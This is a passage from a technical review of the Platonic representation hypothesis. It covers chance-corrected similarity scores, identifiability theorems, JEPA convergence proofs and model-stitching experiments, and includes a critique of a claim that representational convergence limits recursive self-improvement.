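√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1), with P = (tr K)² / ‖K‖²,

where K is the centred table of dot products between a model's representations. P measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. If its activations vary equally along p directions and not at all along others, P equals p. Layers of the same model can therefore have very different chance levels, whereas for neighbour overlap all layers have the same one.

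This matters when one takes the maximum over layers before correcting for chance. Suppose a small language model's best CKA with some vision model is 0.50, and none of its layers has a chance level above 0.10. Its corrected score is about (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.44. A larger language model scores 0.60 at a layer where the chance level is also 0.10, but another layer's chance level is 0.40. After shuffling, the highest score will usually come from that other layer, so the threshold is about 0.40 and the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.33. The larger model appears less similar to the vision model, although its best layer exceeded its chance level by more.

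Shi and colleagues proved that the order can reverse in this way whenever the largest chance level grows fast enough compared with the score itself. They then measured the trend in four families of language models, as the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models:

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
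| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four, the threshold closely followed the largest chance level. In Pythia, the score grew faster than the threshold and the trend remained, although the team had predicted it would weaken.

The shuffling test is still a valid way to check whether two models are more similar than chance. But comparing corrected maxima across models of different sizes is problematic, because the result depends partly on layers that did not contribute to the best score.

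Taking the maximum can't be the whole explanation, however. Shi and colleagues expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88. When they compared only middle layers or only last layers, the correction did not change the sign of the trend in any family.

Even that result depends on data preparation. Huh and colleagues clipped the largest activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, and three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges, and the neighbour trend is less secure than its survival of the shuffling test suggests.

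### Is the collapse an effect of scale?

Shi and colleagues begin their answer to Koepke and colleagues with a theorem about how neighbour overlap is lost. The theorem compares an item's k nearest neighbours in model A with its k nearest in model B. For any distance θ, X is the number of neighbours from model A that lie farther than θ from the item in model B, and Y is the number of other items that lie within θ of it in model B. The number of neighbours that differ between the models is always between X and Y.

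If θ is the distance to the kth neighbour in model B, X and Y both equal the number of replaced neighbours. Increasing θ can only lower X and raise Y, and decreasing it does the opposite. By the theorem, if the distances in model B are independent given those in model A, some θ gives X and Y the same expected value κ. The expected number of replaced neighbours is then within √(κ/2) of κ.

Overlap depends on how many items cross the boundary of the neighbourhood. In a larger collection, the ten nearest items are closer, so smaller disagreements can push items across that boundary. The score at k = 10 therefore depends on much finer distinctions with 15 million items than with 1,024.

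As the set of photographs grew from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When the ratio of k to set size was the same, results for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale.

This is true, but it does little to support the stronger hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had already said they used a larger collection because it tests finer distinctions. The finer test also lowers the score much more for some pairs of models than for others. In Shi and colleagues' own data, making the collection ten times larger reduced overlap by about 73% for vision–language pairs and 38% for pairs of vision models, but only about 2% for language models that differed only in their random seed. The theorem explains why the score falls when two models disagree on details,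 but the vision and language models do disagree on them.

### Same order, different distances

Two models might agree on neighbours but not on distances because one stretches the other's distances without changing their order. Shi and colleagues proved that a difference in training objective can cause this. They studied two contrastive learners, which learn to tell inputs that belong together from random pairs. In an idealised finite world, as data increases, a squared distance D in one learner corresponds to

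2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

in the other, where t is a constant of the setup. This function always rises with D, so both learners end up with the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, but CKA between them stays below 1.

Real networks did not behave this way. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 pictures, and all 64 pairs failed their test of agreement, even on neighbours. For pretrained vision and language models, they compared the best-fitting straight line between the two models' distances with the best-fitting increasing curve of any shape. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy. The models therefore rank distances differently, which stretching cannot explain.

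Another of their theorems shows that two linear autoencoders trained by the same procedure from different random starts almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much data they see. A linear autoencoder compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the output unchanged but can change the distances between representations. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps EEᵀ − WᵀW at its initial value, so the random start permanently affects those distances.

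For two runs on the same data, an invertible linear map still takes one representation exactly to the other. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the distances agree as well. In the experiments, no pair trained by plain gradient descent from ordinary starting weights met the team's standard for CKA. Pairs trained with weight decay reliably met it with 4,096 or more examples, as did pairs that started from very small weights. For a network of this kind, more data alone would not produce the convergence that the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but one network's representations could still be translated into the other's.

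### Where the studies agree

Everyone in this dispute accepts that separately trained vision and language models have something in common. All 204 model pairs share more neighbours than expected by chance, even after correction for the choice of layers, and agreement on the nearest 1% of items holds in collections of millions. Everyone also accepts that fine-grained agreement between images and text is low, and that better language models overlapped more with vision models in the original experiment.

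Agreement on broad concepts may be enough for some kinds of transfer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares language models using the internal vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce each word, and image classifiers using the corresponding vector for each class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's and also works for words left out of the fitting. Because a rotation preserves distances, the similarity seems to go beyond having the same neighbours. But the vectors represent whole words and classes, so the result does not conflict with the disagreement Koepke and colleagues found over individual pictures.

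### Language models compared with each other

Most of this evidence compares vision models with language models, which receive different information. Two language models can receive the same sentence, and they agree much more. On the long Gemini captions, Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 between language models, compared with at most about 0.64 between language and vision models. On the short original captions, the score for two language models from different families fell to 0.75.

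Wu and Khosla (2026) found less agreement in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 models, from older encoder-only models and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on sentences from the web. The average RSA was about 0.53. When they counted only pairs of sentences that were among each other's closest 0.5% in at least one model, the average fell to about 0.10.

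The two studies are not directly comparable because Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers for each pair of models, while Wu and Khosla always used the second-to-last layer and a more varied set of models. The drop to 0.10 also somewhat overstates the disagreement. When sentences are all close together, the distances between them vary little, so small differences between models are enough to change the order of those distances.

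Wu and Khosla also tested which features of language the agreement depends on. They gave one model the original sentences and the other an altered version. Changing the logical scope of a sentence, such as what a "not" or an "every" applies to, lowered agreement more than changing its grammatical structure or who did what to whom. Agreement was also lower among sentences with the same grammatical form (0.33) than across a general sample (0.48). The choice of test sentences therefore affects how similar two language models appear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that model capacity is unlikely to explain alignment by itself because a representation also depends on the input.

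None of these results shows that language models grow more like each other as they improve. Wu and Khosla say they did not measure a trend with scale, and the trends in the Platonic dispute are in the similarity between language models and vision models. The closest evidence comes from Fehlauer and colleagues, who compared models trained from different random seeds and found that only the larger ones grew more alike late in training. Those models were all small and trained on the same data, and the study compared their predictions, not their internal representations.

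## Why separately trained models might converge

Whether models will keep growing more alike depends on why they are alike now. If they are alike because they all recover the structure of the world, models trained on very different data should still converge. But if the similarity comes only from shared web text and standard designs, it should disappear in models that don't share them.

### Three pressures

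Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. One is that every task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If so, general-purpose models should resemble each other more than specialised ones do. They accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane might share very little.

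Greater capacity may also make models converge. If one representation is best for a training objective, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may learn different approximations. Larger models should then be more alike, even if their architectures differ. But a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which could make models less alike. Huh and colleagues therefore add that training favours simple functions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

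These pressures are hard to tell apart because the most general models also tend to be the largest. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the convergence may come from the field's habits, since researchers often want models that resemble people, and they choose designs that suit the available hardware.

### What an idealised learner converges on

Huh and colleagues describe one case in which convergence is exact. Their world is a sequence of discrete events, and images and text each record every event without losing anything. A contrastive learner has to tell observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of two representations becomes

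f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. It is about 3 for two things that occur together 20 times more often than chance.

Because the recording is one-to-one, the picture of an event has the same probabilities as the sentence about it. A learner trained on images and one trained on text therefore learn the same table of dot products, up to a constant. Real data on colours gave some support for this. Representations based on how often colours occur together in images roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception, and so did representations based on text.

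Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the one-to-one assumption fails. Huh and colleagues suggest that models can then align only as far as the information in the two sources overlaps.

### When equal outputs force equal representations

Another line of theory starts from what models output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that compute

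p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

A model is identifiable if its outputs determine its parameters. A network's weights are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the outputs. Roeder and colleagues proved that a language model's outputs do determine its last layer's representation of the text so far, up to an invertible linear map.

The proof is short. For any two tokens a and b, the denominator cancels:

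log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

If two models have the same outputs, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Suppose the representations have M dimensions, and M pairs of tokens have difference vectors that are linearly independent in each model. These vectors form the columns of a matrix L₁ for the first model and L₂ for the second. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x) for every x, so multiplying f₂ by a fixed matrix gives f₁. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, and a language model with tens of thousands of tokens easily has that many.

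The last layers of four GPT-2 models of different sizes were more linearly related than their earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest, since it doesn't cover earlier layers. In small image networks, the relation became more linear with more data and more neurons. But applying a linear map to one model's representations can change its CKA score with another model, so even two models with identical outputs may not have a high score.

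### Why near-equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models can have almost the same outputs but very different representations. They measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, with the most weight on likely outputs.

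Suppose that after "The capital of France is", one model gives "Lyon" a probability of 10⁻⁵ and "banana" 10⁻⁸, and another model swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.00007, but the log ratio of the two words changes from 6.9 to −6.9, and the proof above relies on these ratios. Two models can therefore give nearly the same predictions for anything likely to come up in a conversation but have different geometry for unlikely words.

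Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models by permuting clusters of representations. As they lengthened the output vectors, the KL divergence between the paired models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the models' representations never rose above 0.001.

They also found rearranged clusters in ordinary image classifiers. In one training run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two networks had nearly the same test loss, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction, because the networks' outputs weren't close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. They also restricted the representations to two dimensions, which leaves few ways to arrange ten classes.

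Nielsen and colleagues propose a stricter distance between models that also counts disagreements about unlikely outputs. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the models' representations, as they measure it, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. This dissimilarity doesn't exceed 1 in the cases of interest, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0001 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. In simple synthetic tasks, wider networks came closer by both measures, which fits the capacity argument.

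### The training algorithm

Many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, so convergence may depend on which set training finds. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study a type of deep linear network, which has many layers but no nonlinear functions. They show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates weights using small random batches of data, makes every layer of one network match every layer of another up to a rotation. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data.

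Most of the equally good solutions do not match in this way. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) points out that they all compute the same function and so are equally simple. Capacity and simplicity therefore cannot explain why SGD reaches the matching ones, which the paper attributes to the network's symmetries and to SGD itself. Shi and colleagues found that weight decay makes linear autoencoders' distances agree, which also suggests that the algorithm matters. Neither result covers nonlinear networks, and Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways the matching can fail.

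### A theorem for joint-embedding models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related inputs, called positive pairs. Training brings the two representations in each pair closer together, while another part of the objective keeps the network from giving every input the same representation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn representations that differ only by a single rotation.

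The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states that all look different from one another in every kind of data. Positive pairs must link any two states as often in images as in text. Training must also reach the best solution, which must be unique up to rotation. Images and text are then two ways of labelling the same states, so both models solve the same problem and get the same answer.

Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for an objective that minimises the squared distance between paired representations, while keeping the k coordinates uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let K be the table of how often training pairs each two states, normalised by how common the states are. The best representation consists of K's k leading eigenvectors, apart from a constant one. It is unique up to rotation if there is a gap δ between the last eigenvalue included and the next. If two models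 have different tables, their root-mean-square distance after the best rotation is at most

(2√2 / δ) · ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and δ is the gap for K₂. On this account, models agree to the extent that their training treats the same things as related.

The choice of pairs therefore matters a lot. Two people's captions for one photograph share little besides the scene, and Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs good views. Two altered copies of one caption are bad views because they also share its wording. A network trained on them may use some of its dimensions to represent wording, which a vision model can't match.

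Next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation, which has the same author and style. Balestriero and LeCun show that the next-token loss has the form of a JEPA objective, with the softmax denominator preventing collapse. They predict that language models probably use dimensions to represent style, which would make them inefficient at aligning with vision, but their theorem about wasted dimensions does not cover next-token prediction.

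### How well the prediction held up

To test this, the team trained the same text network in three ways on Flickr captions and compared each version with a separately trained image JEPA. The nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction, compared with 0.010 by chance. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same image at a time raised its score only to 0.043, so pairing the captions was not enough to match the result with good views.

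They then trained on texts about 940 million web images and measured overlap with the vision model DINOv2 on the benchmark from the original Platonic paper:

| Text model | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
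| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

An earlier JEPA with good views reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million. The paper's claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison. The true ratio may be smaller, because the team did not test the next-token model any earlier. Each JEPA sample also contained three texts, so the ratio in tokens is 14.

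The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter models has a bigger problem. An image captioner wrote most of the JEPA's training texts, and it uses CLIP, a vision model trained on matching images and text. The text model therefore indirectly received information about how images relate to language. When the team used only the original web texts and paraphrases written without access to the images, overlap fell from 0.107 to 0.060 in a smaller run. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because all three used the same texts, although the team tuned the settings only for good views.

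None of these experiments meets the theorem's assumptions. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views. Still, the results fit the broader idea that models agree when they learn from similar pairs. DINOv2 agreed more with an image JEPA trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of the same video (0.132).

Some evidence also supports the rotation. The team connected an image encoder to a text decoder with a map fitted on Flickr photographs, then scored the resulting captions against human ones. An unrestricted linear map scored slightly higher than a rotation on Flickr (0.531 against 0.504) but clearly lower on another dataset, COCO (0.635 against 0.802). The extra freedom seems to have let the map fit peculiarities of the Flickr data.

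All this concerns alignment between text and images. Two language models train on the same kinds of text and pair each passage with its continuation in the same way, so they may share information about wording even though it is useless to a vision model. The theory gives no reason to expect them to disagree with each other.

### Shared data

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute similar representations to the structure of the data. They generated artificial languages from grammars with the same high-level rules but different low-level ones, much as English and French can express the same idea in different words. They worked out the best possible next-token predictor for this data, and trained transformers behaved much like it. The theory accounts for why a multilingual model represents translations most similarly in its middle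 layers, and why the similarity grows with data and model quality.

The two languages had similar neighbourhoods, but they shared the same coordinates only when the training data included enough sentences that mixed the languages. Separately trained models have no obvious equivalent of these sentences, so one would expect them to arrange inputs similarly but still need a translator between their coordinates.

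The amount of data also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that language models and text-embedding models agree more about frequent words than rare ones. The proposed explanation is that each model estimates a word's representation with noise that shrinks roughly with the square root of the word's frequency. If so, models would be least alike in their knowledge of obscure subjects, where copying from another model might be most useful.

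### What 162 vision models have in common

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations at once. They showed 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 vision models and reduced each model's table of similarities between the pictures to 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for pictures of food. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores ranged from about 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs for the same model agreed at a median of 0.84.

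A model's average score had almost no correlation with its size (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04), contrary to what the capacity argument predicts. Among 64 models trained on the same data, the type of architecture made no statistically significant difference. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet made no statistically significant difference either. Untrained networks scored near zero, so these dimensions don't come from architecture alone.

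The training task did matter in one family of 25 networks with the same architecture and data. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise, and the type of task explained about 60% of the variation. The whole family also scored well below the typical model. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the family's narrow tasks, which is what the multitask argument would predict.

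Some of the negative results are weak because they rest on too few models to rule out sizeable effects. The comparison of ImageNet versions used 12, and one comparison of training objectives used nine. Researchers also built the models mostly to recognise things people care about. This may partly explain why the universal dimensions were mostly about meaning, and why models with more of these dimensions better predicted human similarity judgments and activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

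Even so, convergence was limited. Dimensions peculiar to one model contributed about as much to its similarity table as universal ones did.

### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the idea that good performance implies a good representation. The team used small networks that take a pixel's position as input and output its colour, so one picture shows everything a network does. One network produced an image of a skull and came from Picbreeder, an earlier project that evolved pictures through open-ended search. The team trained another network with SGD to produce the same skull.

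Drawing each hidden neuron's activity as a picture showed that the two networks were very different inside. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured, because it split single concepts into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affected each other. They compare it to messy code with the same logic copied into many places. The evolved network came closer to having a separate component for each concept, and changing its weights changed the output image in more meaningful ways.

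This does not contradict the identifiability theorem, which requires many possible outputs and covers only the last layer. It also doesn't show that two SGD-trained networks would differ, since the comparison is between two ways of searching for a network. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy domain, and it is not yet known whether large language models are similarly disordered. If they are, copying one component to another model might transfer only part of a skill or bring unrelated behaviour with it.

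### Agreement about data or about reality

Two papers dispute that models, if they do converge, would be converging on reality. *Reality and Practice* notes that the Platonic argument compares only relations between representations, and that its idealised learner recovers a statistic about which observations occur together. The paper offers a reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which models converge on the way people currently use words and images. The shared geometry would then change as usage changes.

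*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a model sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses". Finding a matching state in a second model doesn't help, because that state may also occur in response to the same horses. Landau and Keren argue that determining what a state represents also requires knowing what it does in the model, and that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models develop similar useful structures.

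The objection seems right about what the similarity scores establish, because if every model's training text repeats the same mistake, their representations can agree perfectly about it. This hardly matters for transferring knowledge, since a translator between two models needs only the relations they share. But it does matter for Huh and colleagues' suggestion that convergence might reduce false statements, because models could converge on errors as well as facts.

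### Does convergence limit self-improvement?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, the AI researcher Andrew Trask (2026) draws much larger conclusions from an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which a rotation and rescaling let neurons from one language model work in another. Trask argues that if models contain nearly the same neurons, developers are spending billions of dollars training models to relearn what earlier models learned. Trask suggests they could instead transplant the old neurons and train only on what is new.

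Trask expects this to cause a jump in capability, then a plateau when models run out of new concepts to find. In Trask's view, intelligence "is gathered" rather than grown. A self-improving AI would be like an oil rig that gets better at drilling but can't create more oil, so Trask thinks the worst fears about recursive self-improvement are exaggerated.

The point about cost is reasonable if transplants work well enough, which experiments would have to show. But Trask gives no source for the claim that training merely rediscovers 99.99% of neurons. The most universal dimension in Mahner and colleagues' study scored 0.54, and Balestriero and LeCun's largest good-view text model shared only 16% to 26% of its nearest neighbours with DINOv2, depending on the dataset. These scores don't count neurons, but they don't support a figure close to 100%.

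Even perfect convergence wouldn't imply the plateau. If two models learn the same things from similar data, we learn what such data and training tend to produce, but not how much more a model could learn from experiments or work out by reasoning. Capability can also rise without further convergence. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models reasoned better but were no more aligned with vision.

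A limited supply of concepts would be reassuring only if AI were already close to the limit, and convergence doesn't show where that limit is. Until AI reached it, the much cheaper training that Trask predicts would make each round of self-improvement faster.

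## Model stitching: joining parts of two networks

Trask's idea of transplanting neurons from old models into new ones depends on whether part of one trained network can work inside another. Researchers can test this directly with model stitching. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then measure how much performance drops.

### The procedure

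The researchers first freeze both networks so that their weights can't change. They give the source model an input, take its activations at layer i, pass them through the connecting layer T, and use the result in place of the receiving model's activations at layer j. If f is the source model and g the receiving model, the stitched network computes

g_(>j)( T( f_(≤i)(x) ) ),

where f_(≤i) is the source model up to layer i and g_(>j) is the part of the receiving model after layer j. Training changes only T. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiving model's own error. If it is zero, the source model's layers did the job as well as the ones they replaced, and if it is negative, they did it better.

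The connecting layer T has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. It is normally an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. T applies the same map to every position in image networks and to every token in transformers.

Stitching measures whether one network can use another's representation, which a similarity score such as CKA does not measure. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that adding useless coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original but need not affect stitching, because the connecting layer can give them zero weight. Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other, and the drop in performance is measured in meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy.

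The disadvantage is that the result depends on the task. A connecting layer can discard anything the task doesn't require, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

### Early successes

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers and called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs". Their receiving model was AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet. The source models had a similar structure but entirely different weights. One had also trained on ImageNet, another on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and a third on both. The team trained the connecting layer on labelled ImageNet pictures and measured the error on ImageNet:

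| AlexNet layers replaced | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on both | Source trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a connecting layer, the error was above 99%, as expected if the two networks use different coordinates. Adding a connecting layer made the first two layers nearly interchangeable, whatever data the source model was trained on. The later layers were more specific to their training data, but even the worst combination did far better than chance.

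Bansal and colleagues used stitching to compare two scenarios for training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every good network has its own incompatible internals, while in the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all good networks are alike inside. The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts, using six architectures, and could stitch each pair at every layer with an accuracy penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on non-overlapping sets of images gave similar results.

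Changing the training objective made little difference either. On ImageNet, the team stitched networks trained without labels into a network trained with labels, and the penalty was up to 5 points. A similar pair trained on CIFAR-10 had CKA scores between 0.35 and 0.9, depending on the layer, but a stitching penalty of no more than 3 points. Even a network trained with half of its labels randomised had early layers as good as a normal network's.

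Layers transplanted from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the other way round. These results are consistent with better models learning better versions of the same features.

To test whether the connecting layer was simply learning the task itself, Bansal and colleagues also stitched in layers from an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was high at later layers, so the connecting layer was not simply learning the task there. But the penalty was low at the first few layers, so successful stitching there is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

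### Matching the representation or solving the task

These studies trained the connecting layer to make the stitched network give correct answers, a method called task-loss matching. The method does not require the layer's output to resemble what the receiving model normally gets from its own early layers.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared it with direct matching, which uses only the two networks' activations. If the rows of A are the source model's activations and those of B are the receiving model's activations for the same inputs, direct matching picks the matrix M that minimises

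‖AM − B‖.

This is ordinary linear regression, and it has an exact solution that requires no labels.

The team tried both methods on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Task-loss matching worked at almost every layer, and its worst result on a standard ResNet reached 80% of the receiving model's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others.

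They then trained the direct-matching solution further on the task. Performance rose while the translated activations moved further from the receiving model's own. Some increase in distance was inevitable because direct matching had already minimised it, but CKA also fell. When they stitched a network to itself, they could also deliberately lower CKA below 0.7 with hardly any change in accuracy. Davari and colleagues later did much the same by retraining a network.

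*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows theoretically that kernel alignment, the type of score that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. A high score can therefore guarantee a low error, but a low score doesn't imply that stitching will fail.

A growing distance can be harmless, because direct matching weights all deviations equally, including those in directions that don't affect later layers. A small deviation in an important direction, however, can change the answer. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited the connecting layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task-loss matching did clearly better than direct matching, because the directions with the most variation were not always the most useful. But task-loss matching could also be finding unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer.

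### Joining layers that should not match

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image networks with 10 to 18 layers and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of one network to every block of the other. Stitching worked whenever the source layer was at least as deep as the receiving layer, relative to the length of each network. The team had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. But activations from near the end of one network could be fed in near the beginning of another, and the second network would still classify them correctly.

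This might be harmless, since a late layer already contains the answer and the connecting layer may only have to express it in a form that the early layers pass along. But the connecting layer might also be "hacking" the receiving model with activations unlike any it normally sees. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the translated activations were from the expected ones. The distance was usually greater than with a map trained to match the expected activations, but the difference was smaller than the team had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

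Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence of hacking. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they looked for the layer in the same network that stitched to it best, which should be the layer itself. Direct matching always picked the right layer. Task-loss matching picked it 63.75% of the time in the ResNets and 24.17% in the transformers.

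Some of these mistakes may be near-ties, since many pairs of distant layers reached almost full accuracy. That would make the mistakes less strange, but we still can't use a measure to identify which layers are alike if most pairs score equally well on it.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained separate networks to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, these detectors could completely tell the activations produced by task-loss matching apart from the receiving model's own, even though the stitched networks were very accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the connecting layer initially changed nothing and could have stayed that way. When direct matching gave good accuracy, the activations looked normal.

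Unusual activations may not matter to someone who only wants a working classifier, but they matter more if the aim is to transfer knowledge in general. The receiving model's later layers learned to process normal activations, so there is little reason to expect their other abilities to work on abnormal ones that suit a single task.

### Networks that use different information

A stitched network can also perform well when its two halves have learned to recognise different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise the colour and ignore the digit, and another to recognise the digit and ignore the colour. They then trained the connecting layer on images in which each digit always had the same colour. With the colour network as the source, the stitched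 network was more accurate than the digit network alone at every layer they tried.

Smith and colleagues then used images of plain colour with no digit, so that the colour network could not pass on information about shape, and a receiving model trained only on greyscale digits. After they trained the connecting layer to assign each colour to a digit, the stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the receiving model on its own digits.

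They could even do without the source model. They generated ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. A connecting layer learned to feed these into a digit classifier with full success. The same approach reached 100% at later layers of a large ImageNet classifier, but only about 4–5% at the two earliest joins. They also joined the early part of a photograph classifier to the end of a network that recognises birdsong. On ten categories of photographs, the combination reached 88.4% when joined just before the final layer, compared with 15.4% at the earliest join.

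Smith and colleagues think these combinations work because the activations form well-separated clusters, and geometry shows why that could be enough. Suppose a layer's activations form a single vector, and the source model puts each of ten classes in a tight cluster. If the ten cluster centres span nine dimensions, then for any ten target points, some affine map sends the centres there. The targets can be points that the receiving model already assigns to the desired classes, whatever the clusters originally represented. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy fell when the team added enough noise to blur the clusters together.

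This weakens the case for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, especially at later layers, where classifiers tend to cluster their inputs by class. It also suggests that a transplant can improve accuracy without containing a better representation. Smith and colleagues found that the colour network's layers improved the digit network and that, at some layers, the reverse was also true, but the two networks can't each have the better representation. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the connecting layer itself must be able to improve accuracy. Still, this effect doesn't fully explain why Bansal and colleagues' wide networks improved narrow ones but not the reverse.

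Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity think a failure of task-loss matching can still be evidence that two representations are not functionally similar, because the method can use any map that lowers the task loss. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a good map. In one of their tests, a network trained on images with misleading textures reached at most 49.2% accuracy when stitched into a standard ImageNet classifier, which scores 76.1% by itself. The low score could be due to the training of the connecting layer, which they had not tuned, or to the source model, which was fairly weak at its own task. A failure would be stronger evidence of dissimilarity if it persisted across several training methods and starting points.

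### A test based on what a network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a remedy that checks whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust it until they have an image x′ that the source model represents in almost the same way:

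‖f_(≤i)(x′) − f_(≤i)(x)‖ / ‖f_(≤i)(x)‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ is a small tolerance. They train the connecting layer on these new images, using the receiving model's own response to x′ as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

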